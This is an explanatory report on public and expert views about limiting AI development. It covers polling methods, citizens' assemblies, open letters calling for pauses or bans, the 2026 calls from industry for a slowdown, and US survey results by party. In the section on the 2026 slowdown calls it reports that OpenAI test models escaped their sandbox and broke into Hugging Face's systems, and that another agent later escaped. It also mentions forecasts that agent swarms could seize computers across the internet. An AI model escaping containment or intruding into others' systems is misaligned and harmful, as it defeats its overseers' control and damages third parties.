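# Public and expert agreement on the direction and limits of AI development, and how public deliberation about it is organised

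## What would count as agreement about where AI should go?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks that until recently only people could do, such as writing, translating, programming and proving theorems. A few companies, mainly in the United States and China, build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. How fast these companies should go, what their models should be for and whether anyone should build certain systems at all are now ordinary political questions. Pollsters ask the public and AI researchers about them. Governments, charities and some of the companies have convened groups of citizens to discuss them, and legislators and voters have begun to settle a few.

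Politicians and campaigners who cite this evidence often say that "the public agrees" about AI. The claim means little unless they also say what people agree on, how many agree, and how their views were gathered.

### Facts, aims, pace and limits

Two people can want the same policy for opposite reasons, or share all the same values and still vote differently. In *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, the political theorists Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006) distinguish a policy preference from the values behind it and from beliefs about what the policy would cause. People may agree on any one of these three and disagree on the other two.

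Their example is the Bloomfield Track, a road through protected rainforest in the far north of Australia. One group put the local community first, believed the road served it, and wanted to keep the road. Another group put the forest first, believed the road damaged it, and wanted the road closed. But some people who also put the forest first wanted to keep the road, because they thought tourists would go home caring more about the rainforest. They agreed with the first group about what to do with the road, even though they shared the second group's main value.

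The same division works for AI. Values become aims, which cover what AI should be for and what it must not endanger. Beliefs become facts, which here include forecasts, such as whether AI will replace most jobs or whether people can keep control of systems more capable than themselves. Policy opinions are better split into pace and limits, because many people have a view only on pace. "AI is moving too fast" is a view on pace. A limit specifies which systems it covers, what nobody may do with them, and who decides. "No company may train a model above a certain size without a government licence" is a limit, and a person who wants AI to go slower may well oppose it.

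Agreeing on an aim for AI can be far from agreeing on a limit. Suppose, for example, that four people all want AI to stay under human control.

- Anna believes that the present methods of control are good enough and that developers abroad are careless, so she opposes any limit that would let them take the lead.
- Ben believes that the methods need years more work. He wants a pause, a temporary halt until they are ready.
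- Chloe believes that no method will ever hold a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. She wants a ban, with no end date.
- David shares Ben's view of the methods but trusts no government to run a pause, and would have the companies bind themselves.

Each of them can reject the other three proposals by appealing to the aim they share. They may not even mean the same thing by it, since "control" can mean an off switch or a vote in parliament. A public dispute in 2026 was somewhat similar. In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), the Associated Press reported that leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown, meaning continued development at a deliberately lower pace, so that regulation could catch up. President Trump resisted, arguing that China would gain an advantage. The disagreement about pace was at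 least partly a disagreement about what China would do.

Survey researchers have long known that people can agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it. For *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, Prothro and Grigg (1960) interviewed random samples of registered voters in two university towns, Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Between 94.7 and 98.0 percent endorsed general statements about democracy, majority rule and the rights of minorities, but agreement did not reach 90 percent on any of ten concrete cases that followed from those statements. Nearly everyone thought that each citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy. Yet most respondents in each town would have let only taxpayers vote in a referendum on tax-funded projects, and most in each would have kept a Communist from running for mayor.

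Prothro and Grigg's results from two towns in 1960 are weak evidence about AI, though they chose towns with many highly educated voters, among whom they expected the most agreement. Their explanation applies to AI better than their percentages do. They wrote that people who refused a Communist the right to speak were presumably thinking about Communism and had nothing against free speech. A concrete rule raises considerations that the principle left out. With AI, these might be the rule's cost, the agency that would enforce it, or the party that proposed it.

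People who disagree about a rule may still accept that the other side's values are legitimate and its beliefs credible, or agree on which options are worth debating. Dryzek and Niemeyer call this meta-consensus. They consider it easier to reach than agreement on the policy itself, and often more useful. In the case of AI, someone who wants a ban might accept that competition with China is a real concern and still want the ban.

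### Majority, cross-group agreement and consensus

A majority is more than half. Consensus is a much stronger word, though people use it loosely. Prothro and Grigg took it to mean near-unanimity, and would not apply it even to the three-quarters majority needed to amend the United States Constitution. By that standard, consensus about AI means that nearly everyone agrees, in every major group of the population. There is no exact threshold, but 90 percent is a fair guide and 60 percent is far too low.

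Much of what pollsters find about AI falls in between and can be called cross-group agreement, which exists when a majority of each group compared gives the same answer. The groups might be both parties or every country surveyed. A national majority does not guarantee cross-group agreement. If two parties were the same size, and 95 percent of one and 33 percent of the other favoured a proposal, 64 percent of their combined members would favour it even though 67 percent of the second party opposed it.

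A recent poll happens to have the same total but a very different split. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults between September 24 and 28, 2026. Labow reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) that 64 percent said AI in the United States was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said "too fast". Both are majorities, so this is cross-group agreement, but it is not consensus, because more than a third of all adults and 46 percent of Republicans did not give that answer.

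The answer also concerns only pace. An adult who said "too fast" might have wanted a new law, a pause, or just more caution from the companies, and the question did not distinguish between these. The same respondents agreed more about one aim, with about eight in ten saying it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control.

### Samples and margins of error

A sample of 2,140 people can represent some 270 million if they are chosen at random. In a probability sample, pollsters draw respondents at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, so they know each household's chance of selection. NORC keeps a standing panel of people chosen this way, called AmeriSpeak, and draws from it for each poll. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026), the technical statement for a July poll on the same panel, reports that the list behind the panel covers about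 97 percent of American households and that NORC recruits by mail, email, telephone and visits to the door.

People are invited at random, but they choose whether to respond. About a quarter of the households that NORC approached joined the panel, and about 30 percent of the panel members invited to the July poll completed it, for a cumulative response rate of 7.4 percent. Pollsters use weighting to correct some of the resulting imbalance. If too few young men respond, for example, each one counts as more than one person. The weights are set so that the sample matches the census on age, sex, race, education and region. AP-NORC also weighted by vote in the 2024 presidential election.

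The margin of error measures how far a result may stray merely because chance picked these people and not others. Pollsters usually state it at the 95 percent level: if they repeated the poll many times, about 95 results in 100 would fall within the margin of the true figure. For a simple random sample of *n* people the margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

where *p* is the share who gave the answer. The margin is widest when *p* is one half, and by convention pollsters report that widest value. For 2,140 people it comes to 1.96 × √(0.25 / 2,140), or 2.1 percentage points.

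Yet Labow gives a margin of 2.9 points, which is larger because of weighting and the design of the panel. When some respondents count double and others half, the result depends more heavily on fewer people, which increases random error. Sampling some kinds of household more heavily and correcting for it afterwards can have the same effect. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect, the square of the ratio between the reported margin and the margin for a simple random sample of the same size. Here it is about 1.9, so the 2,140 interviews carry roughly as much information as 1,140 from a simple random sample would. Reporting the larger margin is a more honest account of the poll's accuracy.

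The September poll had a margin of error of 2.9 points, so the national share for "too fast" lies between about 61 and 67 percent, a safe majority. The party figures are less certain because each rests on only part of the sample. In a slightly larger poll in April 2026, AP-NORC (2026) reported margins of 2.6 points for all adults, 3.8 for Democrats and 4.3 for Republicans. If the Republican margin in September was a little wider, as the smaller sample suggests, the true share of Republicans who think AI is moving too fast could be anywhere from 49 to 59 percent. A Republican majority is therefore likely but not certain, and the Associated Press's own reporters wrote in Fortune of "only about half" of Republicans. Democrats are clearly more worried than Republicans, since the 22-point gap is far larger than chance could produce.

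Many polls on AI use opt-in samples, which are cheaper. Companies recruit volunteers through advertisements, reward sites and the like, then weight the sample to resemble the population. No one knows the chance that a given person would be included, so the formula above cannot be used. For that reason, AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American professional association of pollsters, restricts the margin of error to probability samples. Opt-in pollsters sometimes print a "credibility interval" instead, which looks the same but is valid only if the assumptions of the pollster's statistical model are correct.

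Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* describes a test from 2021. Researchers put the same questions to three probability panels and three opt-in samples of about 5,000 people each, and compared the answers with 28 figures known from government data. The probability panels were off by 2.6 points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. For adults under 30, the opt-in error was 11.2 points. Much of the opt-in error seemed to come from people who clicked "yes" to everything. Eight percent of opt-in respondents said yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1 or 2 percent on the panels. Such people would add a few points to the support for any limit on AI that a pollster asked them to approve, and a few points to the support for its opposite. All three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or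 9 points, which suggests that people who join panels are more public-spirited than the rest.

Opt-in polls have probably become less reliable since 2021. At the association's conference in May 2026, the pollster Gary Langer, in *Opt-in Online Research* (2026), described a study that found signs of AI bots in 6 to 19.6 percent of cases on most of the opt-in panels it examined, and in 41 percent on one. Some opt-in results are still useful. An error of six points would not overturn a result of 80 to 10, though a result of 53 to 47 from volunteers shows very little. Comparisons between two versions of a question within one sample are also less affected by such errors than the percentages themselves.

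No margin of any kind covers a badly worded question, which can move answers by more than sampling does.

### Polls, consultations and mini-publics

A poll's respondents represent the whole population, including people who have hardly thought about AI, and they learn only what the questions tell them. The resulting percentages estimate how the population would have answered that week. Polls are the right way to find out how many people hold a view, but a poor way to find out what those people would think after hearing the case against it.

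In an open consultation, a government or company publishes a proposal or a set of questions and invites anyone to reply. Respondents choose themselves, and they tend to be firms, campaign groups, professional bodies and worried individuals with a stake or a strong opinion. Their knowledge varies widely, and some know far more than the officials who wrote the questions. Their replies often contain good arguments, objections and technical detail, but they can't be used to estimate public opinion. Ten thousand replies in favour of a ban show that ten thousand people wanted one enough to write, but not what share of the public agrees. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, accordingly lists public consultation and representative deliberation as separate methods in its guidelines for governments.

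The deliberative mini-public is an attempt to get both a fair cross-section and an informed opinion. It is a small group, chosen by lot to mirror the population, that learns about an issue and discusses it. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, set out the usual procedure, which runs roughly like this:

1. Organisers send invitations to a random sample of some 10,000 to 30,000 people, and enter those who accept in a lottery.
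2. A stratified draw picks between 30 and 200 members, so that the mix of ages, sexes and social backgrounds matches the population. Politicians and people with a personal or professional interest in the matter may not take part.
3. The members receive a briefing. Depending on the subject, the learning phase takes anything from a day to a few months.
4. Experts and interested parties appear before the members and answer their questions.
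5. The members discuss what they have heard, partly in small groups and partly all together, with a neutral facilitator and a seating plan that mixes people of different views.
6. They vote on recommendations. Often only those with more than 75 percent support go to the policymakers.

A citizens' assembly is the long form of deliberation. Its roughly 100 members may meet for some 20 days, and they write the recommendations themselves. In a deliberative poll, pollsters survey a random sample before and after briefing and discussion, ideally alongside a control group that did not take part. The result is the change in the answers, and the participants write no joint recommendations.

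Mini-publics tend to end in wide agreement. Kyi and colleagues cite a study in which three quarters of the proposed policies won the support of more than 90 percent of members. These figures are not comparable with a poll's. Even a random sample of a hundred people would have a margin of error of almost ten points, and most people who are invited decline. Members, unlike poll respondents, can also rework a proposal until nearly all of them accept it, and some theorists suspect that pressure to conform accounts for part of the agreement. Deliberation also doesn't always produce wide agreement. Dryzek and Niemeyer report that when twelve citizens deliberated on the Bloomfield Track, a road, none of the five options was at first the favourite of more than four jurors. By the end, only seven of the twelve wanted the road closed.

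Uptake is what a government or company then does with the result. In Ireland a parliamentary committee reviews an assembly's recommendations and reports on them to the government, but in many places nobody has to respond. The OECD's *Planning, implementing, and evaluating a citizen participation process* advises public authorities to start such a process only if citizens can still influence the decision.

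## Which limits on AI development have been proposed, and who backs them?

Proposals on AI development range from banning superintelligence, to pauses, slowdowns and compulsory safety standards, to having governments remove obstacles to faster progress. Many first appeared as open letters, which campaigners keep short to attract as many well-known signatories as possible. Few of these texts fully define the limit they propose.

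### A ban, a pause and red lines

The *Statement on Superintelligence* is the strictest proposal with a long list of backers. The Future of Life Institute, an American charity concerned with the risks of AI, published it in October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it safely and keep control of it, and the public strongly supports the attempt.

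Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies most of today's AI, were among the first to sign. Susan Rice, once Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, also signed. More than 100,000 people later added their names, but the heads of the frontier AI companies did not.

The signatories did not say who would judge whether scientists agree or the public approves, or how a regulator would recognise a superintelligence before a company had finished building one. They also differ over what they signed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described it as a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense. Still, a prohibition with no end date is a ban by the ordinary meaning of the word, even if its supporters hope to lift it.

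An older proposal would have immediately paused the training of models that a ban on superintelligence would still allow. In March 2023 the same charity published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter whose signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose it if the companies did not agree to one quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk. No frontier company paused. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, that same month, and it went on to train frontier models.

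Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, did not sign the letter and still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. In his view, the models of the time could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so there was little to learn from them. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that studying their risks felt like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says that nobody could answer what to do with the extra time. The letter did propose a use for it, though the proposal concerned rules more than experiments. Laboratories would write shared safety protocols, outside experts would audit them, and governments would set up regulators.

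Red lines prohibit particular uses and behaviours of AI without limiting how fast companies can build more capable models. In September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, issued the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that no AI system may do and that nobody may use AI for, and to enforce the agreement. Their examples included putting AI in charge of launching nuclear weapons and letting it copy itself without human approval, but they left the choice of lines to governments. The absence of a limit on pace may be why some people at frontier companies could sign, including Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI.

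### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

The calls for a slowdown in 2026 came from inside the leading companies, unlike the 2023 letter, which came mostly from outside them. In July, models that OpenAI was testing got out of their closed test environment and broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About a week later, on 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition to the US government.

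The AI employees who signed the petition argued that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could control, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the United States to lead work on international technical and political tools for controlling the pace, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a Chinese report on the petition. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) likewise describes a request for the means to slow AI if that became necessary.

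Amodei had signed the petition, and on 12 September he went further. In his essay he wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and gave two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. It had hurt nobody and cost little, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could seize control of computers across the whole internet. An extra year or two, he thought, would let researchers greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order:

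1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need help from governments, since the law makes some agreements between competitors difficult.
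3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is keeping to it.

Under this plan, unlike a pause, companies would keep training models throughout. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Musk both responded favourably within days. OpenAI says it also paused training and testing of its most capable models that September, after an agent escaped from another closed environment.

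Both companies made new proposals on 30 November. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He still rejected a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The delay is a sacrifice for a company in a race, but it is much shorter than the extra year or two he had hoped for in September.

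Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all frontier companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable themselves, and a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also contains the view that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. As Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the two men did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits in his commentary, also titled *People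 must remain in control of the future*. That is a little unfair, because a duty to show safeguards would be a real constraint if somebody enforced it, but so far the proposal includes neither a specific limit nor an enforcer.

They did suggest a yardstick. A week earlier Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed tying limits for the whole industry to perplexity, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a passage of *N* words it is

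exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. (In practice the units are often fragments of words.) A model that gave every actual word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and would be as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower scores, so a limit would be a floor, a score below which no company might go without showing its safeguards.

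A limit of this kind would still allow a company that had reached it to improve its models through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Companies already use this method, which can make a model much better at programming, for example, without making it better at predicting text.

### Standards without a slowdown

Governments can also require companies to test their models and publish the risks without limiting how fast they build. Anthropic has long asked for compulsory risk assessments of commercial models, and some American states already require something similar. In September Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. One country can impose such standards without waiting for China, they cost companies less than a delay, and they produce information needed to set any later limits.

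Standards can be too slow to negotiate. One that takes two years may well describe models that nobody uses any more. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likened political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a day to say hello. He wrote that in four years AI models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

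In November Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law that combine the two approaches. Three are standards, covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The other two would restrict the pace of development, one with speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement and the other more generally. A legislator who voted for only the three standards could still truthfully claim to support AI safety.

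The White House chose voluntary standards. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called the accord morally binding. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that companies can still decide how much oversight they will have and what it will cover (Wheeler, 2026, *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*).

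The accord's title is misleading to readers of the October 2025 statement. On the same day, Trump ordered the federal government to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI". In this official usage, the term includes ordinary chatbots, so a ban on super intelligence would ban all AI.

### The case for acceleration

Trump resists a slowdown mainly because he thinks China would gain from it. If American companies slowed down and Chinese companies didn't, an authoritarian rival might end up with the most capable systems and the military and economic power that comes with them. Amodei shares this fear and wants to keep restricting the export of advanced chips to China. The two disagree about whether the United States can slow down without losing its lead. If China keeps its pace, a slowdown that sets American companies back a year preserves their lead only if they are more than a year ahead.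 Otherwise, it requires an agreement with China that both sides can verify, and nobody has shown that they can get one. Some cooperation is possible, since even the Trump administration has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline would commit both countries to far less than a slowdown would.

The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Amodei has reason to take this argument seriously. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. If he is right about the cures, each year of delay means another year of deaths from those diseases. A slowdown is justified only if it prevents something worse, so the case for it depends heavily on how likely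 a catastrophe is.

Some researchers think advocates of such limits overstate the danger. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI resembles electricity: inventors may move fast, but businesses and public bodies take decades to reorganise around their inventions, which gives society time to adapt. They would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict who may build models, partly because restrictions concentrate power in a few companies.

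The attack on Hugging Face can support either view. People who trust ordinary security work might expect a new technology to bring intrusions like this one, which harmed nobody and cost little, and better security is the natural response. Amodei's argument depends on a forecast of what more capable agents could do within a year. If the forecast is right, defences built after the first disaster will come too late. Neither side can probably prove its case before the year is over.

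Others suspect the motives of those who ask for a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objected to the July petition on the day it appeared, and said that spreading fear of AI and centralising its regulation was the greater danger. Huxiu also reports suspicions that leading companies were trying to use regulation to change the rules because they had begun to fall behind. A limit on pace may protect whoever is ahead when it begins, because rivals can no longer overtake by moving faster. Amodei presents a similar effect as a benefit, saying that a coordinated slowdown would let frontier companies do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

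Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, has the same suspicion but draws the opposite conclusion. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed to slow everyone down. Yet he agrees that competition makes the risks worse, and he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. A self-interested proposal may still be a good one, and the proposer's self-interest is a better reason to have someone else write the rules than to have no rules. Self-interest also explains the companies' positions better than the signatories', since Meta's chief scientist signed the July petition although Zuckerberg opposed it.

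### What a signature shows

Signatures, like replies to an open consultation, can't measure opinion, even among experts, because nobody counted the people who read a text and declined to sign it. The 1,134 names on the July petition might be a large share of the researchers at those companies or a small one. Employers may also affect the number. Anthropic publicly backed the petition and its chief executive had signed it, so signing was easy for its staff, and some may have found it awkward not to. A signature from someone at Meta probably shows more conviction.

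The wording of a public statement matters at least as much as the number of signatures, as two texts from 2023 show. Ten weeks after the letter calling for a pause, the Center for AI Safety, an American research charity, published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories hold that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it, though none of them had signed the letter.

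| | *Pause Giant AI Experiments* | *Statement on AI Risk* |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | All AI laboratories, or else governments | Nobody in particular |
| What they must do | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Treat the risk of extinction as a priority |
| For how long | At least six months | No period given |
| Could a frontier company sign and carry on as before? | No | Yes |

The one-sentence statement showed that the people building frontier AI took the possibility of human extinction seriously, which many commentators had doubted. But people could sign it whether they supported a ban or thought the best protection was for a careful company to develop advanced AI first.

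Many early signatories of the 2023 letter signed it for reasons other than belief in the six-month pause it demanded. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked early signatories why they had signed. Relatively few were worried mainly about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, and many did not expect a pause to happen or to achieve much. Some wanted to start a debate, or to register their alarm at how fast the companies were competing.

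The July petition had a similar reception. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report carried by ABC11, said the signatories were urging the government to slow AI development, although they had asked for the tools to do so. Anthropic said it supported the petition. OpenAI also supported it, but more guardedly. It said that at some unspecified point AI might speed up its own development so much that the world would have to control the pace, and that it hoped to help develop the means to do this.

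## Do Americans want AI development slowed or stopped?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast and want the government to regulate it more. Far fewer seem to want development to stop. Democrats hold these views more strongly than Republicans, but both parties lean the same way on pace and regulation.

### Opinions about pace

At least four polls in 2026 asked Americans whether AI was moving too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. In February, 63 percent said it was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Pew surveyed 5,119 adults, as reported in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). In an early May YouGov (2026) poll for The Economist, 71 percent said AI was moving too fast. Three weeks later, YouGov asked a similar question, "Do you think AI is advancing too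 quickly or too slowly?", and 65 percent said too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, 64 percent said the same.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure | Too fast, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | Probability, 5,119 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | Opt-in | 71% | 27% | 2% | – | 71% |
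| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | Opt-in, 1,604 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| Labow, for AP-NORC | 24–28 September | Probability, 2,140 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – | 65% |

The polls in the table were done by different pollsters in different months, so they are not sound evidence of a trend in worry about AI. The plain "too fast" figure rose by eight points in the spring and then fell back. If the people who were not sure are left out, it fell by about ten points between February and September.

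Pew and the second YouGov poll let people say they didn't know, and 16 and 12 percent did. In the other two polls, the three opinions add up to 99 or 100 percent, and the share who called the pace about right is five to eight points higher. Some people without a firm view probably pick the middle answer when they have to choose. YouGov interviews only citizens from an opt-in panel, while Pew and AP-NORC use probability samples of all adults. AP-NORC also asked specifically about AI development in the United States. Eight percent called it too slow, four times the highest share in the other polls, and some of them may have been comparing it with China's.

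All four polls do show a large majority for "too fast" over "too slow", and no plausible error in the samples would reverse that.

In a fifth poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University used random dialling to interview 1,397 adults by telephone between 19 and 23 March. It asked them whether AI development was "moving faster than you expected", more slowly, or at about the speed they had expected. Fifty-one percent said faster. This doesn't show whether they want development slowed, because someone can be surprised by the speed of AI and pleased about it.

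### Slower, but not stopped

On 18 September, six days after Amodei published his call for a slowdown, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. They held this view even though most of them worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found the same reluctance in an earlier online survey of 2,519 adults, conducted in October 2025. Just over a quarter agreed that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits, while half disagreed, and 61 percent supported research involving AI. In the second YouGov poll, 22 percent agreed with the most alarming argument for a ban, which is that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds a superintelligence. Fifty percent disagreed and 28 percent were not sure.

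These answers are compatible with support for a ban on superintelligence, a narrower question on which advocacy groups have polled. A person could want superintelligence banned, other frontier models slowed, and medical research with AI to continue at full speed.

Most Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed a probability panel twice in 2026, with 1,330 respondents between 17 February and 20 March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July. It asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In the summer, 68 percent said too little and 8 percent said too much, according to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Eighty percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said too little. With 515 Republicans in the sample and a design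 effect of 1.67, the Republican figure has a margin of error of about 5.6 points, so the majority is larger than the margin of error, but not large. In the first wave, 43 percent of those who expected AI's impact on the country to be very positive also said the government had done too little, according to the center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026).

Americans agree less when asked about particular rules. Quinnipiac asked how the federal government should treat AI-generated images and audio in political advertisements. Thirty-eight percent wanted a ban, 45 percent wanted advertisers to disclose them, and 11 percent wanted no regulation. More than eight in ten favoured some rule, but neither rule had a majority. Fifty-one percent opposed the military's use of AI to select targets, and 36 percent supported it. Respondents split 45 to 44 on its use in surveillance for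 security purposes.

The most widely supported restriction in these polls is on building AI data centres. Quinnipiac found 65 percent against an AI data centre in their community and 24 percent for it. The second YouGov poll found 60 percent against and 24 percent for, and the second Annenberg survey found 61 and 14. People who oppose data centres do not necessarily oppose AI itself. When Quinnipiac asked opponents for their reasons, 72 percent chose electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. But those were the only three reasons listed, so opponents could not say that they mainly wanted to slow AI down.

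### What has changed

Polls track changes in opinion reliably only when the same pollster asks the same question of the same kind of sample. Even then, part of any difference is due to chance. The margin of error for the difference between two separate polls is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, so if each poll has a margin of 3.3 points, the margin for the difference is about 4.7 points.

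Americans have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. Quinnipiac found that the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent. The share saying the government was not "doing enough to regulate the use of AI" rose less, from 69 to 74 percent (Quinnipiac University, 2026). If the first poll was about as precise as the second, that five-point rise is only just larger than sampling error could explain.

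The two Annenberg surveys were taken four months apart, and 1,241 people answered both, so changes in their answers can't be due to different people being sampled. Opposition to a local data centre rose by 11.8 points overall and by 12.5 points among people who answered twice (95 percent interval 9.0 to 16.1), so the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance. Opinion on regulation moved by about three points, and the share expecting AI to be bad for the country fell from 42 to 39 percent, but both of these changes could be due to chance.

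Pew Research Center (2026) has the longest series, having asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In December 2022, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, 38 percent were more concerned. That share reached 52 percent by summer 2023 and hardly moved through June 2026, when it was again 52 percent. The question may hide some change, since a person who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is far more concerned now would give the same answer both times. The share who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs did rise, from 64 percent in August 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026.

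Other polls show different trends. Gallup (2026) describes two years of improving attitudes followed by a cooling in 2026, which was strongest among young adults. YouGov polling cited in Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) shows negative views rising from 34 percent to just over 50 percent in three years. Each result may be correct for the question asked. Together, they are better evidence for a claim about jobs than for a general "backlash".

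### Where the parties agree

AP-NORC asked how important six aims should be in the government's approach to AI. The table shows how many people called each one extremely or very important.

| Aim | All adults | How the parties compare |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AI under human control | About 8 in 10 | Similar, with large majorities in both |
| Protect American workers | About 8 in 10 | Similar, with majorities in both |
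| Minimise environmental harm | A majority | Democrats higher |
| Grow the economy | A majority | Republicans higher |
| Promote technological innovation | About half | Similar |
| Compete with other countries such as China | Slightly under half | Republicans higher |

Human control and the protection of workers come closest to consensus in the poll, with about 80 percent support and agreement across groups. Labow also lists innovation as common ground, and the parties do give similar answers, but only about half of adults rate it highly, so each party is divided internally to a similar degree. The environment and economic growth have national majorities, but these are weaker evidence of agreement because one party contributes more than its share. Competition with other countries, the main argument against a slowdown, lacks even a national majority.

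People who disagree about an aim may also disagree about the facts behind it. In the second Annenberg survey, 58 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans expected AI to be bad for the environment, and people who expect little harm have less reason to prioritize preventing it. The gap was smaller for jobs, where 66 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans expected AI to be bad, which fits the agreement between the parties on protecting workers.

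Answers about competition with China are more puzzling. Republicans care more about the issue than Democrats do, yet in the first Annenberg survey only 4 percent of Republicans and 5 percent of Democrats thought AI would affect it positively. Some respondents may have taken "negative" to mean that America would fall behind, and others that the rivalry would get worse.

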